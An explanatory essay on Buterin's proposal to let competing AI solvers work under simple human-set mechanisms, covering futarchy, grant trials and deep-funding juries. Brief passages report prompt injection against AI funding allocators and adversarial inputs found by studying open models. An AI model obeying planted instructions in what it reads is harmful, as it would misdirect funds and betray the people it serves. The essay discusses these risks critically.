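# Buterin's "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel"

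## Why Buterin wants AI to work under rules that humans set

In "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", published on his blog on 28 February 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposes running institutions with a lot of AI labour and a small amount of human judgement. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain he devised in 2013 (Roberts, 2026). A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep in agreement. Ethereum also runs programs, so strangers can pool money and let a program release it only when agreed conditions are met. A group that holds funds and makes decisions through such rules is a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. The proposal is part of d/acc, Buterin's wider programme of favouring technologies that protect over those that harm, which he first set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023).

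Buterin starts from what people like and dislike about democratic structures in governments, workplaces and DAOs. They like that power is spread out, that no one person can change the organisation's direction on a whim, and that decisions can draw on what many people know. They dislike that most voters know little about the question and few think hard about it, because a single vote seldom changes the outcome. Then either turnout falls, which makes the organisation easier to capture, or voters copy some influencer and power concentrates again. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists low participation and concentration of power among the well-documented failures of DAOs. The problem is worst in a DAO that funds hundreds of projects, since hardly any member will read hundreds of applications.

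### A few hundred bits

In Buterin's metaphor, AI provides the power while people choose the direction. People contribute perhaps a few hundred bits of information, each carefully considered. AI systems take those bits as their objective function, the measure of success they try to maximize, and make a very large number of decisions to that end.

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a jury answers 100 questions on an eight-step scale, each answer picks one of 8 = 2³ possibilities and carries at most 3 bits. The jury therefore supplies at most 300 bits, about as much as 37 characters of plain text. The actual total is lower because jurors do not use every step equally often. For example, if half the answers fall on one step and the rest spread evenly over the other seven, each answer carries about 2.4 bits and the jury supplies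 240.

A little information can direct many decisions because it is only used to choose among proposals that somebody else has worked out. Picking one of 1,000 rival plans takes about 10 bits, however long the plans are. A jury with 300 imperfect bits therefore has enough information to tell better plans from worse ones, though not enough to write any of them. The drawback is that the AI systems must guess about anything people care about that the questions don't cover.

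Buterin places this approach between direct voting and delegation. Members have too many decisions to make if they vote on everything, but very little say if they only choose a delegate.

### The case against one AI in charge

A much easier way for a group to use AI would be for its members to write their wishes into a text file, put the file in a language model's standing instructions, connect the model to the internet and give it control of the group's money and accounts. Buterin expects many groups to do something like this and thinks it will be good enough for many purposes. He objects to using it for institutions that have to last, based on a standard he had proposed five years earlier in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020).

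In that essay, a mechanism is an algorithm plus incentives. It turns what many people submit into a decision, as an auction turns bids into a sale. The mechanism is credibly neutral if people can see, just from its design, that it does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral (ETH is Ethereum's currency). Giving Bob 1,000 coins because insiders know that he wrote a lot of code is not, even if Bob deserves them. Participants need the mechanism to be fair, and they also need to know that everyone else can see that it is. Otherwise they have reason to fear that the others will abandon it the next day.

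Buterin's 2020 essay gives four rules for building such a mechanism, and in 2025 he scored a language model at 0 out of 4.

The designer of a mechanism should not write specific people or outcomes into it. In a market, if Charlie's widgets are useless, buyers stop buying them, and the price system reveals this without anyone having to decree it. Training, by contrast, gives a model many preferences about particular people and outcomes, including some that its developers never intended. Buterin pointed to research suggesting that major models value lives in Pakistan far more highly than lives in the United States.

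The code should be open, and anyone should be able to verify that the rules are running correctly. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but nobody can yet interpret them well enough to rule out a hidden bias. This is arguably the harshest of the four marks, since outsiders can at least use published weights to rerun a decision and confirm that the organisation used the model it promised.

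The mechanism should be simple, because complexity makes favouritism easier to hide. A designer with fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that produce almost any result. With one or two parameters, the designer might still favour a broad class such as the rich, but would struggle to favour a particular firm. Buterin put the Kolmogorov complexity of a language model (the length of the shortest program that reproduces it) at tens of billions of bits, roughly the same as all American federal, state and local law combined.

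Finally, the rules should rarely change. Each revision gives the designers another chance to help their friends, with current knowledge of who would gain. AI develops so fast that an organisation would want to replace its governing model about every three months. It could freeze the model instead, but then an outdated system would control the money and attackers would have years to study it. Buterin concluded that putting an AI in charge may in practice give power to whoever upgrades it.

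A score of zero does not by itself rule out a governing AI. In the 2020 essay, Buterin also warned against purism. He wrote that a mechanism can be credibly neutral and still be terrible, and that where no neutral mechanism exists yet, an imperfect one may have to serve for a time. His case against a governing AI therefore depends on having an alternative that is more neutral and also works.

### AIs as players in a simple game

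The alternative is to make a simple mechanism the rules of the game and let AIs be the players. Buterin had drawn this distinction a year earlier in *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (30 January 2024), which sorts the uses of AI on blockchains by the AI's role. An AI can be a player in the game, an interface that helps a user understand the game, part of the rules, or the objective, as when people build a blockchain system to produce a trustworthy AI. Buterin rated AI players the most viable use and urged the most caution about AI in the rules, such as an "AI judge" that settles a DAO's subjective decisions.

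Buterin's reason was that a model inside the rules causes problems whether it is closed or open. If it is closed, outsiders cannot verify how it works, and the DAO is no better than a centralized service. If it is open, attackers can study their own copy until they find inputs that fool it. A DAO might hide the model and use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that it ran correctly without revealing its contents. Buterin saw two difficulties with this. First, the proofs required extra computation. They multiplied the work of a model's matrix multiplications by less than four, but multiplied the work of the nonlinear steps between them by about 200. He hoped that research would reduce this. Second, hiding the model protects it less than it seems to, because an input that fools one model often fools another with a similar task. Hiding too much also makes it harder to detect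 anyone who corrupts the training data.

An AI player has the same weaknesses, but other players can beat it. Buterin's example was the prediction market, where contracts pay out according to a future event and their prices act as forecasts. A $50 subsidy is too small to attract experts to a question, but he estimated that an AI cost less than $1 an hour to run, so thousands of AIs could trade on it. The profit on any one question would be tiny, but building a generally good forecaster might earn millions. AIs could also handle the early rounds of most disputes over the outcome, leaving people to rule only where both sides had committed large sums. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) quotes him as calling designs of this kind, where the mechanism stays much as before and AIs take over as players, "the most immediately promising and the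 easiest to get right".

In the February 2025 post, Buterin expanded this from a remark about blockchain applications into a design for governance. He compared it to a market economy, where the rules are a fairly crude system of property rights, courts settle edge cases and slowly build up precedent, and entrepreneurs supply the intelligence. Similarly, a player (or solver) might be an open model, a closed one, a swarm of models or a person working with an AI, and the designer doesn't need to know which. This design does much better against the four rules because no model is part of the mechanism, the game is open even if some players are closed models, its few parameters leave little room for the designer's biases, and it can stay the same while the players change every three months.

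A contest among AIs would still not be perfectly neutral. Buterin had conceded in 2020 that block rewards favour people with cheap electricity, and the contest would presumably favour AIs with the most computing power. The entries might also lack variety, since a hundred entrants may all have built on the same two or three models. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, objected to uniformity in the AI industry itself, criticising a vision of giant data centres that are all copies of the same thing. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he argued that safety should not depend on one laboratory holding a decisive lead.

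Buterin warned again about building a single AI into the rules on 13 September 2025, after a security researcher showed that outsiders could manipulate a chatbot with access to its user's private data. He wrote on X that "naive 'AI governance'" was a bad idea. If an AI allocates funding, he warned, people will plant instructions to it wherever it might read them, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. Better values in the model would not remove this risk. Malicious actors could game an AI agent even when it is perfectly aligned with the people it serves, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs.

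In the same post Buterin recommended info finance, his name for designing a market to draw out a fact that someone wants to know. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*, anyone could contribute a model or trigger a spot check, and a human jury, helped by language models, would evaluate the result. Buterin argued that this would be more robust because the models would differ from one another, and because both their builders and outside speculators would earn money by catching faults quickly. The second reason looks stronger than the first. He said in 2024 that an input that fools one model often fools others, so variety alone might not stop a well-made attack.

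### Checking an answer and finding one

Buterin argues that human effort can stay small because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In sudoku, his example, a solver may have to try and discard many possibilities, while a checker only has to confirm that the finished grid keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. In his design, an open market of solvers finds the answers and a mechanism run by people checks them.

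Institutions rarely face questions whose answers can be checked as conclusively as a sudoku solution. No such check can show, for example, that a project deserved 3 per cent of a fund. ForkLog quotes Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the Ethereum-based company EigenLayer, as objecting in reply to the September post that conditional markets are weak for funding public goods, because the question of what is most worth funding often has no correct answer even in the future. Kannan also expected developers to solve the problem of planted instructions fairly quickly.

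If Kannan is right about planted instructions, he has answered the September warning but not the argument from neutrality. A model that nobody could trick would still have biases that nobody could inspect and an owner who could change it. His point about missing answers is harder to rebut. It applies most directly to futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on goals and let conditional prediction markets choose the policies, because those markets need something measurable to settle on. Buterin's other mechanism, distilled human judgement, uses a jury's considered opinion in place of the missing fact. Jurors answer a small sample of the questions, and the mechanism scores each solver's full set of answers against that sample. This gives solvers a definite target, but the target is what jurors think, so if jurors are consistently wrong in some way, good solvers will learn to make the same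 mistakes.

### Incentive smoothing

Buterin claims a further benefit, incentive smoothing, which he divides into diffusion and confusion, two terms from cipher design. Diffusion means that no single action of the voting mechanism has a large effect on any one party's interests. Confusion means that the link between a vote and its effect on a given party is complicated and hard to compute. His real-world example is the rule of law. A legislature that respects it passes general rules, which other people interpret, instead of awarding $200 million to a named company, so a bribe to a legislator buys less.

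As an invented example, suppose a DAO votes directly on a $50,000 grant to one company. The company could gain by spending up to $50,000 on bribes, and it knows it needs yes votes. Now suppose jurors instead answer 100 questions comparing projects, and their answers decide which solver's division of $1 million among 1,000 projects takes effect. One juror's answer might raise or lower the company's share by $200, depending on the other answers and the solvers' submissions. A bribe would then be worth at most $200 to the company, which couldn't be sure which answer to buy.

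Confusion also affects honest people. A juror who cannot trace the effect of an answer has little chance to learn from it, and a project that loses money may struggle to see why. Smoothing also does not protect against the people who pick the jurors and write the questions, a much smaller group whose choices affect every payment.

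## Prediction markets: humans choose the measure, AI traders forecast it

Buterin made the general case for info finance in *From prediction markets to info finance* (November 2024), three months before the steering-wheel post. He wrote that the designer must "start from a fact that you want to know" before building the market (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, 2024).

All finance reveals some information, but often not the kind people need. Some websites let users trade tokens tied to a person's reputation, but Buterin thought those prices were too vague and too prone to bubbles to be very informative. A contract on one well-defined event is more useful. After Venezuela's election in July 2024, Buterin assumed that the protests against Nicolás Maduro would fail. Then he saw that traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had bet over $100,000 at odds implying a 23 per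 cent chance that Maduro would be overthrown, and he began to follow the news. Maduro stayed in power, but Buterin had learned from the price that the challenge was serious.

The 2024 essay already used the metaphor, with the market as the engine and a non-financial mechanism that people trust as the steering wheel. In a February 2025 post, Buterin made AI the engine. That post develops futarchy, one use of prediction markets, and does not use the term "info finance".

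Buterin also returns to his argument that AI traders make small markets worthwhile. He expected even markets with $10 of trading to produce fairly good information.

### Futarchy step by step

Futarchy separates what voters want from what they believe will achieve it, two things that an ordinary ballot mixes, as Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) explains. The members of a DAO first agree on a measure of success, M, such as its revenue next year. When someone proposes a plan, traders price three contracts:

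- one pays 1 if the DAO chooses YES, and otherwise nothing;
- one pays M if the DAO chooses YES, and otherwise nothing;
- one pays M if the DAO chooses NO, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose the first contract trades at 0.5, the second at 60 and the third at 50. The second pays only if YES wins, so its price is the probability of YES multiplied by the value of M that traders expect if YES wins. Traders therefore expect M to be 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 under YES and 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 under NO, so the DAO adopts the plan. Many real markets instead refund every trade on the losing option, so the two contracts trade directly at 120 and 100.

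The members' role is to choose M, but they may do little of the choosing themselves. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people might decide the exact question and the values built into it, and the members would then approve the result in a routine vote.

### When the higher price misleads

The same three prices can appear even when the plan has no effect on M. Suppose M is 130 in good times and 90 in bad times, whichever option the DAO picks, and good and bad times are equally likely. Suppose also that the DAO tends to approve plans when times are good, perhaps because its leaders see sales figures before the traders do.

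| | Good times | Bad times | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the DAO chooses YES | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| M under either option | 130 | 90 | 110 |
| Value of "M if YES" | 0.5 × 0.75 × 130 = 48.75 | 0.5 × 0.25 × 90 = 11.25 | 60 |
| Value of "M if NO" | 0.5 × 0.25 × 130 = 16.25 | 0.5 × 0.75 × 90 = 33.75 | 50 |

The prices again imply 120 and 100, and they are correct. M is higher on average when the DAO chooses YES, but only because the DAO is more likely to choose YES in good times.

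*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, compared this with confounding in medical studies, where a hidden common cause links a treatment to an outcome. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made the same point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using the example of Tesla's chair considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard rumours that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. Firing him would suggest that the rumours were true and that she might go on to damage Tesla. The share price conditional on firing him could then be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would help.

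Letting the prices make the decision would keep out a chair with private motives, but it can also lead the market to favour the worse option. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other. A should have the slightly higher price because it is slightly more likely to land heads. But if traders may discover which side B always lands on before the market closes, B is the better purchase. If it is heads, B's price will rise and the contract will pay, and if it is tails, the price will collapse and buyers will get their money back.

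According to a theorem in the same post, changing the payouts does not help as long as cancelled bets are refunded. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when a market goes ahead, but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where the organiser cancels it. Cancellation refunds them both equally, so under any such payout rule they should bid the same amount despite holding different beliefs about the plan.

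### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both the coin example and a harder variant produce badly biased prices. He had discussed the problem since 1999 under the name decision selection bias. He argues that it arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and somebody decides after that. A competent organiser can avoid this sequence by letting insiders trade, announcing the decision time in advance, and deciding immediately after reading the price.

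This works in the example above. If traders learn that times are good before the final price, "M if YES" trades at 0.75 × 130 = 97.5 and "M if NO" at 0.25 × 130 = 32.5. Both prices imply a value of 130, so the plan no longer appears to have a benefit. In bad times, both imply 90.

Bolton Bailey, a reader of Dynomight's, tested the two coins in a real market and revealed coin B's nature a day before closing. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were correct. Dynomight then designed a harder variant, in which the organiser is equally likely each day to settle the market at once or reveal the coin. A fair price for B is then about 74 cents until the close. A trick coin with a 45 per cent chance of heads would still trade at about 62 cents, above the better coin. Hanson proposes running a separate market before each possible decision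 time, with "wait" as a third option.

Organisers can also make some decisions at random. If the DAO tossed a coin between YES and NO, each would be equally likely in good times and bad, so both conditional values would be 110. But if a coin decided every plan, the market's forecasts would go unused. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, therefore describes rolling two dice and tossing the coin only on a double one, which has a 1 in 36 chance. Traders would look at prices conditional on that roll.

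Hanson's less demanding suggestion is to reject at random about 5 per cent of the plans the system would otherwise accept. A commenter asked whether the contracts would have to single out those random rejections, and the example suggests that they would. If traders price all rejections together, the value under NO rises only from 100 to about 101, because ordinary rejections in bad times far outnumber the random ones. A contract that pays only after a random rejection is worth 120, the same as under YES, which correctly shows that the plan has no effect. But that contract would come into force in only 2.5 per cent of cases, so traders would tie up money in bets that the organiser nearly always refunds.

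Dynomight and Hanson agree more than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, provided people treat the prices like any other observational statistic. Hanson thinks serious distortion is rare and that careful timing removes most of it. Their disagreement matters most for organisations whose leaders know things they cannot reveal to traders. Those organisations would also have to do the most to apply Hanson's remedies.

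### What better forecasters can fix

A perfect AI forecaster would still price the contracts in the table at 60 and 50, since those are the correct prices. Better forecasting would not change the fact that they reflect a correlation rather than a cause. AI traders could help with timing, though. If they trade on public news within seconds, less of it will be missing from the last price before the decision. They cannot do the same for private knowledge unless someone who has it trades.

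Conditional questions are also harder to learn from than ordinary ones. If an AI forecasts whether a bill will pass by June, it will know the answer by June. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* notes that in futarchy the organiser closes the market on a rejected policy because the event it was about can no longer happen. After 1,000 decisions between two options, a forecaster has made 2,000 conditional forecasts but can check only the 1,000 about the chosen options. It has never seen the difference between the two options in the same case, so a strong record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that an AI can judge what a policy will change. Making decisions at random would provide some of the missing evidence, but it would sometimes mean doing the wrong thing.

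### The grants trials

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, compared futarchy with a committee in 2025. Its Grants Council and a futarchy market each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The measure was growth in total value locked, the dollar value of users' deposits in a project, across a family of networks that share Optimism's software. The experiment ran for 84 days, from 20 March to 12 June, and forecasters used play money.

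The market's picks did better by about $32.5 million, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. Two of the five projects were the same on both lists, so the comparison depends on the other three on each list. One outlier, Balancer & Beets, accounts for most of the gap. The council had ranked it sixth, one point short of being selected. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst, while the council's picks performed closer to the middle.

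The prices were poor forecasts. Traders expected the market's five picks to grow by about $239 million in total, but the actual figure was about $31 million, according to one reply to the findings. Optimism suspects that play money gave traders no reason to avoid inflated numbers, and that some traded to win grants for projects they favoured. Play money may be less to blame than Optimism suspects. Servan-Schreiber (2026) argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the idea that such markets need real stakes, though he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years. With real money, traders would still have an incentive to push up the price of a project they favoured, but doing so would cost them more.

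One respondent who had voted on the council's side said the council was a poor control group because its members saw little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to review applications as usual, and that the council itself had chosen to do it differently.

A more basic problem is that the question asked how much each project would grow if it received the grant. Measuring the grant's effect would also require a forecast of growth without it. A project heading for $50 million either way would outrank one that the grant would lift from nothing to $40 million. In Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, a follow-up comment compared projects just above and below the cut-off, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical prices (0.41237 and 0.41201). Grants seemed to raise growth, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the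 analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily miss a real benefit, but the result fits the suspicion that traders were good at spotting projects that were already growing.

This was also a weak test of AI traders, because Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters. When play tokens are free, people can gain by opening many accounts, even if those accounts forecast badly, so an organiser has little choice but to screen such accounts out. Bots are welcome in Buterin's design because those that forecast badly lose their own money.

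The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, ran a market with real money that July. The Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* describes a contest among four lending services for $100,000, with five days of trading and a result a month later. Morpho won. Walsh's *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (2025) reports $70,000 of trading and a $207 million rise in Morpho's average deposits. It also lists a separate $250,000 grant for incentives on Morpho, so the rise cannot be attributed entirely to the market's choice.

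### MetaDAO and decisions with money at stake

The longest trial is MetaDAO, which has run futarchy on the Solana blockchain since November 2023. Organisations that use it generally use their own token's price as M, and a proposal passes if traders value the token more with the proposal than without it. They therefore don't have to define a new measure or wait months for the result, but this approach serves token holders, whose interests may differ from those of users or the public.

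Early markets attracted little trading. By early 2025 MetaDAO had handled 62 decisions for nine organisations, and Galaxy's figures for the second version of the platform imply an average of about $54,000 of trading per decision. Use has since grown, though not steadily. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026) reports that decision markets control $50.5 million in 22 DAOs. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* puts MetaDAO's revenue at $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $2.52 million the quarter before.

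In March 2026 one of these markets closed down a business, Ranger Finance. Holders of its token had accused the team of misstating revenue for 2025 and proposed returning the treasury to investors. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million left the treasury and its trading pool, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets*. Supporters thought investors had protected themselves without a court, while opponents thought poorly informed traders had forced a wasteful outcome. The case probably suited futarchy better than most, since traders could use the cash in the treasury to estimate the token's value if the proposal passed.

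### Manipulation and disputed measures

Anyone who wants a proposal to pass can try to bid up the market in its favor. In theory, this only gives other traders a chance to profit, because they can sell to the manipulator at an inflated price. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's founder says that Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of the DAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to push the market his way. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. The mispricing was easy to see, and his opponents had the money to exploit it. But Buterin's 2024 essay warned that if everyone trusted the odds completely, a rich trader could move them and nobody would dare to bet the other way.

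Some attacks leave no mispricing for other traders to correct. For example, a large holder might announce that she will sell all her tokens if her proposal fails. Traders then rightly expect the token to be worth less if the proposal fails, so it passes even though it creates nothing of value. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways proposers can create this kind of price gap. It concludes that futarchy based on token prices cannot yet be both secure and open to all proposals, so it needs human reviewers. This is awkward for Buterin because reviewers who can block proposals bring back the discretion that a credibly neutral mechanism should remove.

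The measure can fail too. In Optimism's trial, both the market and the council ranked Rocket Pool among their top two, but its measured growth was zero. People had apparently confused deposits of the project's token, which could grow across the networks, with deposits in the project itself, which the rules counted. The trial also measured deposits as a seven-day average, so with enough real money at stake, a trader could have moved funds in for the final week. Servan-Schreiber mentions recent scandals over manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. In both cases, the easiest way to win a bet may be to interfere with whoever reports the result. AI traders would not solve these problems, and might find ways to exploit them sooner than people do.

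### Markets that people want to bet in

By February 2026, Buterin was complaining that prediction markets were drifting into short-term betting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists neglected questions, such as whether a housing policy will lower rents and by how much. Many of these are conditional, take years to settle or are hard to settle at all, while sports bets bring in money now. Futarchy relies almost entirely on the neglected kind of question.

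Prediction markets need someone willing to pay for their forecasts. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, Dan Schwarz, who created Google's internal prediction market in 2020, concedes that bettors may be the only people using these markets, and judges the markets' worth by demand from firms, media and policymakers. A DAO that runs on futarchy has that demand by definition, since it acts on the market prices, but it must also pay for the markets. The Uniswap Foundation committed $250,000 to the company that built its conditional markets, and the first of those markets was used to decide where $100,000 should go.

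## Human juries that score competing AI answers

Futarchy cannot help with questions that no event will settle, such as how much credit each of several thousand software projects deserves. Buterin proposes distilled human judgement for these questions. Suppose an organisation has a million of them. Each solver submits a full list of answers, and a jury carefully answers about 100 of the questions. The mechanism then combines the lists in the proportions that best fit the jury's answers. The combined list is used to answer all million questions, and each solver's reward depends on their list's share of it.

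Solvers don't know which questions the jury will get, so they have to answer all of them carefully. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, compares solvers to students who must study every topic because any of them may come up in the exam.

### The scoring rule

Jurors compare two items at a time and say how many times more one deserves than the other. Buterin prefers these comparisons because people are bad at judging amounts in the abstract. Coinlive reports his example of people offering $80 to save 2,000 birds and the same amount to save 200,000.

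If a juror says that B deserves r times as much as A, and a list gives them weights a and b, the list's penalty is

(ln(b ÷ a) − ln r)²

The penalty for each comparison is the squared difference between the log of the list's ratio and the log of the juror's ratio. The mechanism adds up these penalties over all the jury's comparisons. Because of the logs, overstating a ratio gets the same penalty as understating it by the same factor. If the juror says 3, lists with ratios of 6 and 1.5 each get a penalty of 0.48.

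Suppose a juror says that B deserves 3 times as much as A, and two lists give weight to A, B and other items.

| | A | B | B ÷ A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.164 |
| List 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.083 |
| One third of list 1 plus two thirds of list 2 | 0.133 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |

The blend fits exactly, so list 2 earns two thirds of the reward and list 1 earns one third. List 1 earns a share despite its higher penalty because its error offsets the error in list 2.

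An exact match to one jury answer is weak evidence that a blend is accurate, since any two lists that err in opposite directions can be combined to produce it. Matching 100 answers at once is harder, but a blend of several hundred varied lists may still match most of them, including the jurors' mistakes. This is overfitting, and the blend could then do badly on the other 999,900 questions. Organisers can hold back some of the jury's answers for a final test, but that leaves fewer to fit.

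A small sample is also likely to miss cheating confined to a few answers. If a solver inflates a friend's project in 1,000 of the million answers, a random sample of 100 has about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

### Dividing credit across a graph

Deep funding uses this method to divide money among projects that depend on one another. Jurors and solvers estimate what share of the credit for one project belongs to another, so they don't have to estimate what a small piece of code has done for the world. The mechanism then multiplies the shares along each chain of dependencies. Each project also has an originality score, the share it keeps for its own work. Yeung and colleagues suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which builds on Google's Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum that depends on little else.

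Buterin's February 2025 post has a sample graph in which one contributor receives credit by two paths:

0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.047

On the first path, a direct contributor to Ethereum gets 20.5 per cent of the credit and passes on 60 per cent of that. The contributor whose share is being calculated gets 17.3 per cent of the amount passed on, which is $2.13 of a $100 donation. The other path adds $2.54, for a total of $4.67 (the post truncates it to $4.66).

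### The rounds so far

The original challenge opened in December 2024 with prize money from Buterin. The organisers' site, *SCALING HIGH QUALITY*, offered $170,000 to software projects and $50,000 for winning models and shared knowledge. Jurors compared Ethereum's main components with one another and compared some of the thousands of smaller packages those components use.

A trial run followed in late 2025, covering 45 repositories, each of which holds a project's code. According to the organisers' *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, experts made 700 comparisons, 30 entries competed to predict them, and the winning model's list divided funds among the repositories. But the organisers don't give the sum, and in the same report they describe the next round as the first to distribute money. The figure of 700 is also approximate, since the public file has 628 comparisons and the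 organisers kept some in reserve.

The trial also included a prediction market on the jury's answers. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that others could trade, and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 loss as the cost of the information.

The market then became the main mechanism. The next round is part of GG24, a series run by the Ethereum funding platform Gitcoin. Market prices divide $350,000 among 98 repos and their dependencies, and the jury's answers settle the bets. If go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum, ended with a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 0.8, it would be allocated $35,000, keep $28,000, and pass $7,000 to its dependencies.

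Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for the change. With fixed prizes, a builder gains by submitting many models and collecting on whichever does best. In a market, a trader has to back each prediction with money, but can specialise in the few repos they know about. However, the new system was more complicated and had little money in it. At the organisers' last count, about 50 evaluators had supplied some 500 judgements and model builders had traded only $1,500. The organisers planned to settle the markets after Gitcoin's following round, GG25, and their report contains no final allocation.

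### How far jurors agreed

In the original challenge, 51 jurors cast 611 votes by the end of March 2025. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) looked at pairs of projects that exactly two jurors had judged. The two jurors picked the same winner 63 per cent of the time for Ethereum's main components and 89 per cent of the time for the more varied packages beneath them, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If jurors judge independently and are all equally reliable, these figures imply that a juror sides with the better-supported project about 75 per cent of the time in the closer comparisons between main components and 94 per cent in the easier ones between packages. The samples were only 60 and 28 pairs, so the true rate of agreement for the main components could plausibly be anywhere from just above 50 per cent to 75 per cent.

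The close cases matter more for funding, because the main components receive money first. Jurors were also worse at judging how much better one project was than at judging which was better. Allan Niemerg, who built a new tool for jurors, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the jurors' median answer was that one project was 5 times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best reconciled all their answers implied a median of 1.8 times. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a code editor. Solidity received about a quarter of the funding in the reconciled weights, and the juror had no way of seeing this effect.

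Squared penalties give such answers a lot of weight. If a list puts Solidity at 5 times Remix, the 999 adds about 28 points to the list's penalty. An ordinary error by a factor of two adds 0.48, so one extreme answer counts as much as 58 ordinary errors. For the market, the organisers later adopted the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. If it switches from one to the other at an error of 1, the 999 still counts as much as 20 ordinary errors.

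In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez measured the influence of individual jurors in the trial's training data. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4 per cent of the total, changed the projects' weights by 34 per cent on average. Removing any other juror changed them by less than 6 per cent. Nearly four fifths of the pairs had only one juror each, so there was usually no second judgment to offset an unusual one.

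Buterin wants jurors to give a few carefully considered answers, but kronosapiens found little sign that longer thought improved their answers and suggests asking for more answers, made faster. The evidence for this is thin, because kronosapiens inferred thinking time from the gaps between votes and could compare jurors only with each other, since nobody knows the right answers.

Recruiting jurors has been harder than designing their questions. Niemerg's tool, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025 with a repost from Buterin, but after about three months only roughly 20 people had completed the whole process. Most of the data came from personal requests, and nearly all the data on dependencies came from the programme's lead sitting down with the code's maintainers. Niemerg now recommends that no repo receive money until someone connected with it has served as a juror. This would bring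 in people who know the code, but it would also add up to 98 jurors with a stake in the result.

### Did the solvers need the jury?

Gasquez had nine language models make 612 comparisons of the trial's repos, and turned these into weights without using any of the jury's data. The weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, and adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve their score. The models predicted the jurors well, which supports Buterin's claim that AI can extend human judgement cheaply. The result also suggests that the jury's answers added little to the assumptions about Ethereum already built into the models.

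More elaborate methods often failed. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, kwachunling describes a neural network that treated the comparisons as a graph. It reached the provisional top ten but scored nothing on the final hidden test, which kwachunling attributed to overfitting. Gasquez found that simply fitting weights to the training answers would have earned a place in the top three, though this method gives no useful weights for projects the jury never saw.

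A starker case came from GG24, where the organisers released jury weights for 50 of the 98 repos in June 2026. An entrant called Achankun writes in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that three months of modelling had reduced the error on the public leaderboard to 0.2555. Copying the 50 released weights and giving the other 48 repos almost nothing cut it to about 0.00000000005, which took first place. The resulting list would be a terrible way to divide money. The organisers held back other jury data for the final ranking, which should penalise the list, but entrants were still waiting for that ranking when they posted their accounts.

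In notes also titled *Deep Funding*, Gasquez makes a more fundamental objection, that no process exists for checking whether the final weights are any good. He also asks why organisers don't base payments directly on the jury's comparisons. They probably could for 98 repos. AI is much more useful for the thousands of dependencies, which no jury could cover, but the organisers had only about 240 judgements on dependencies to test it against.

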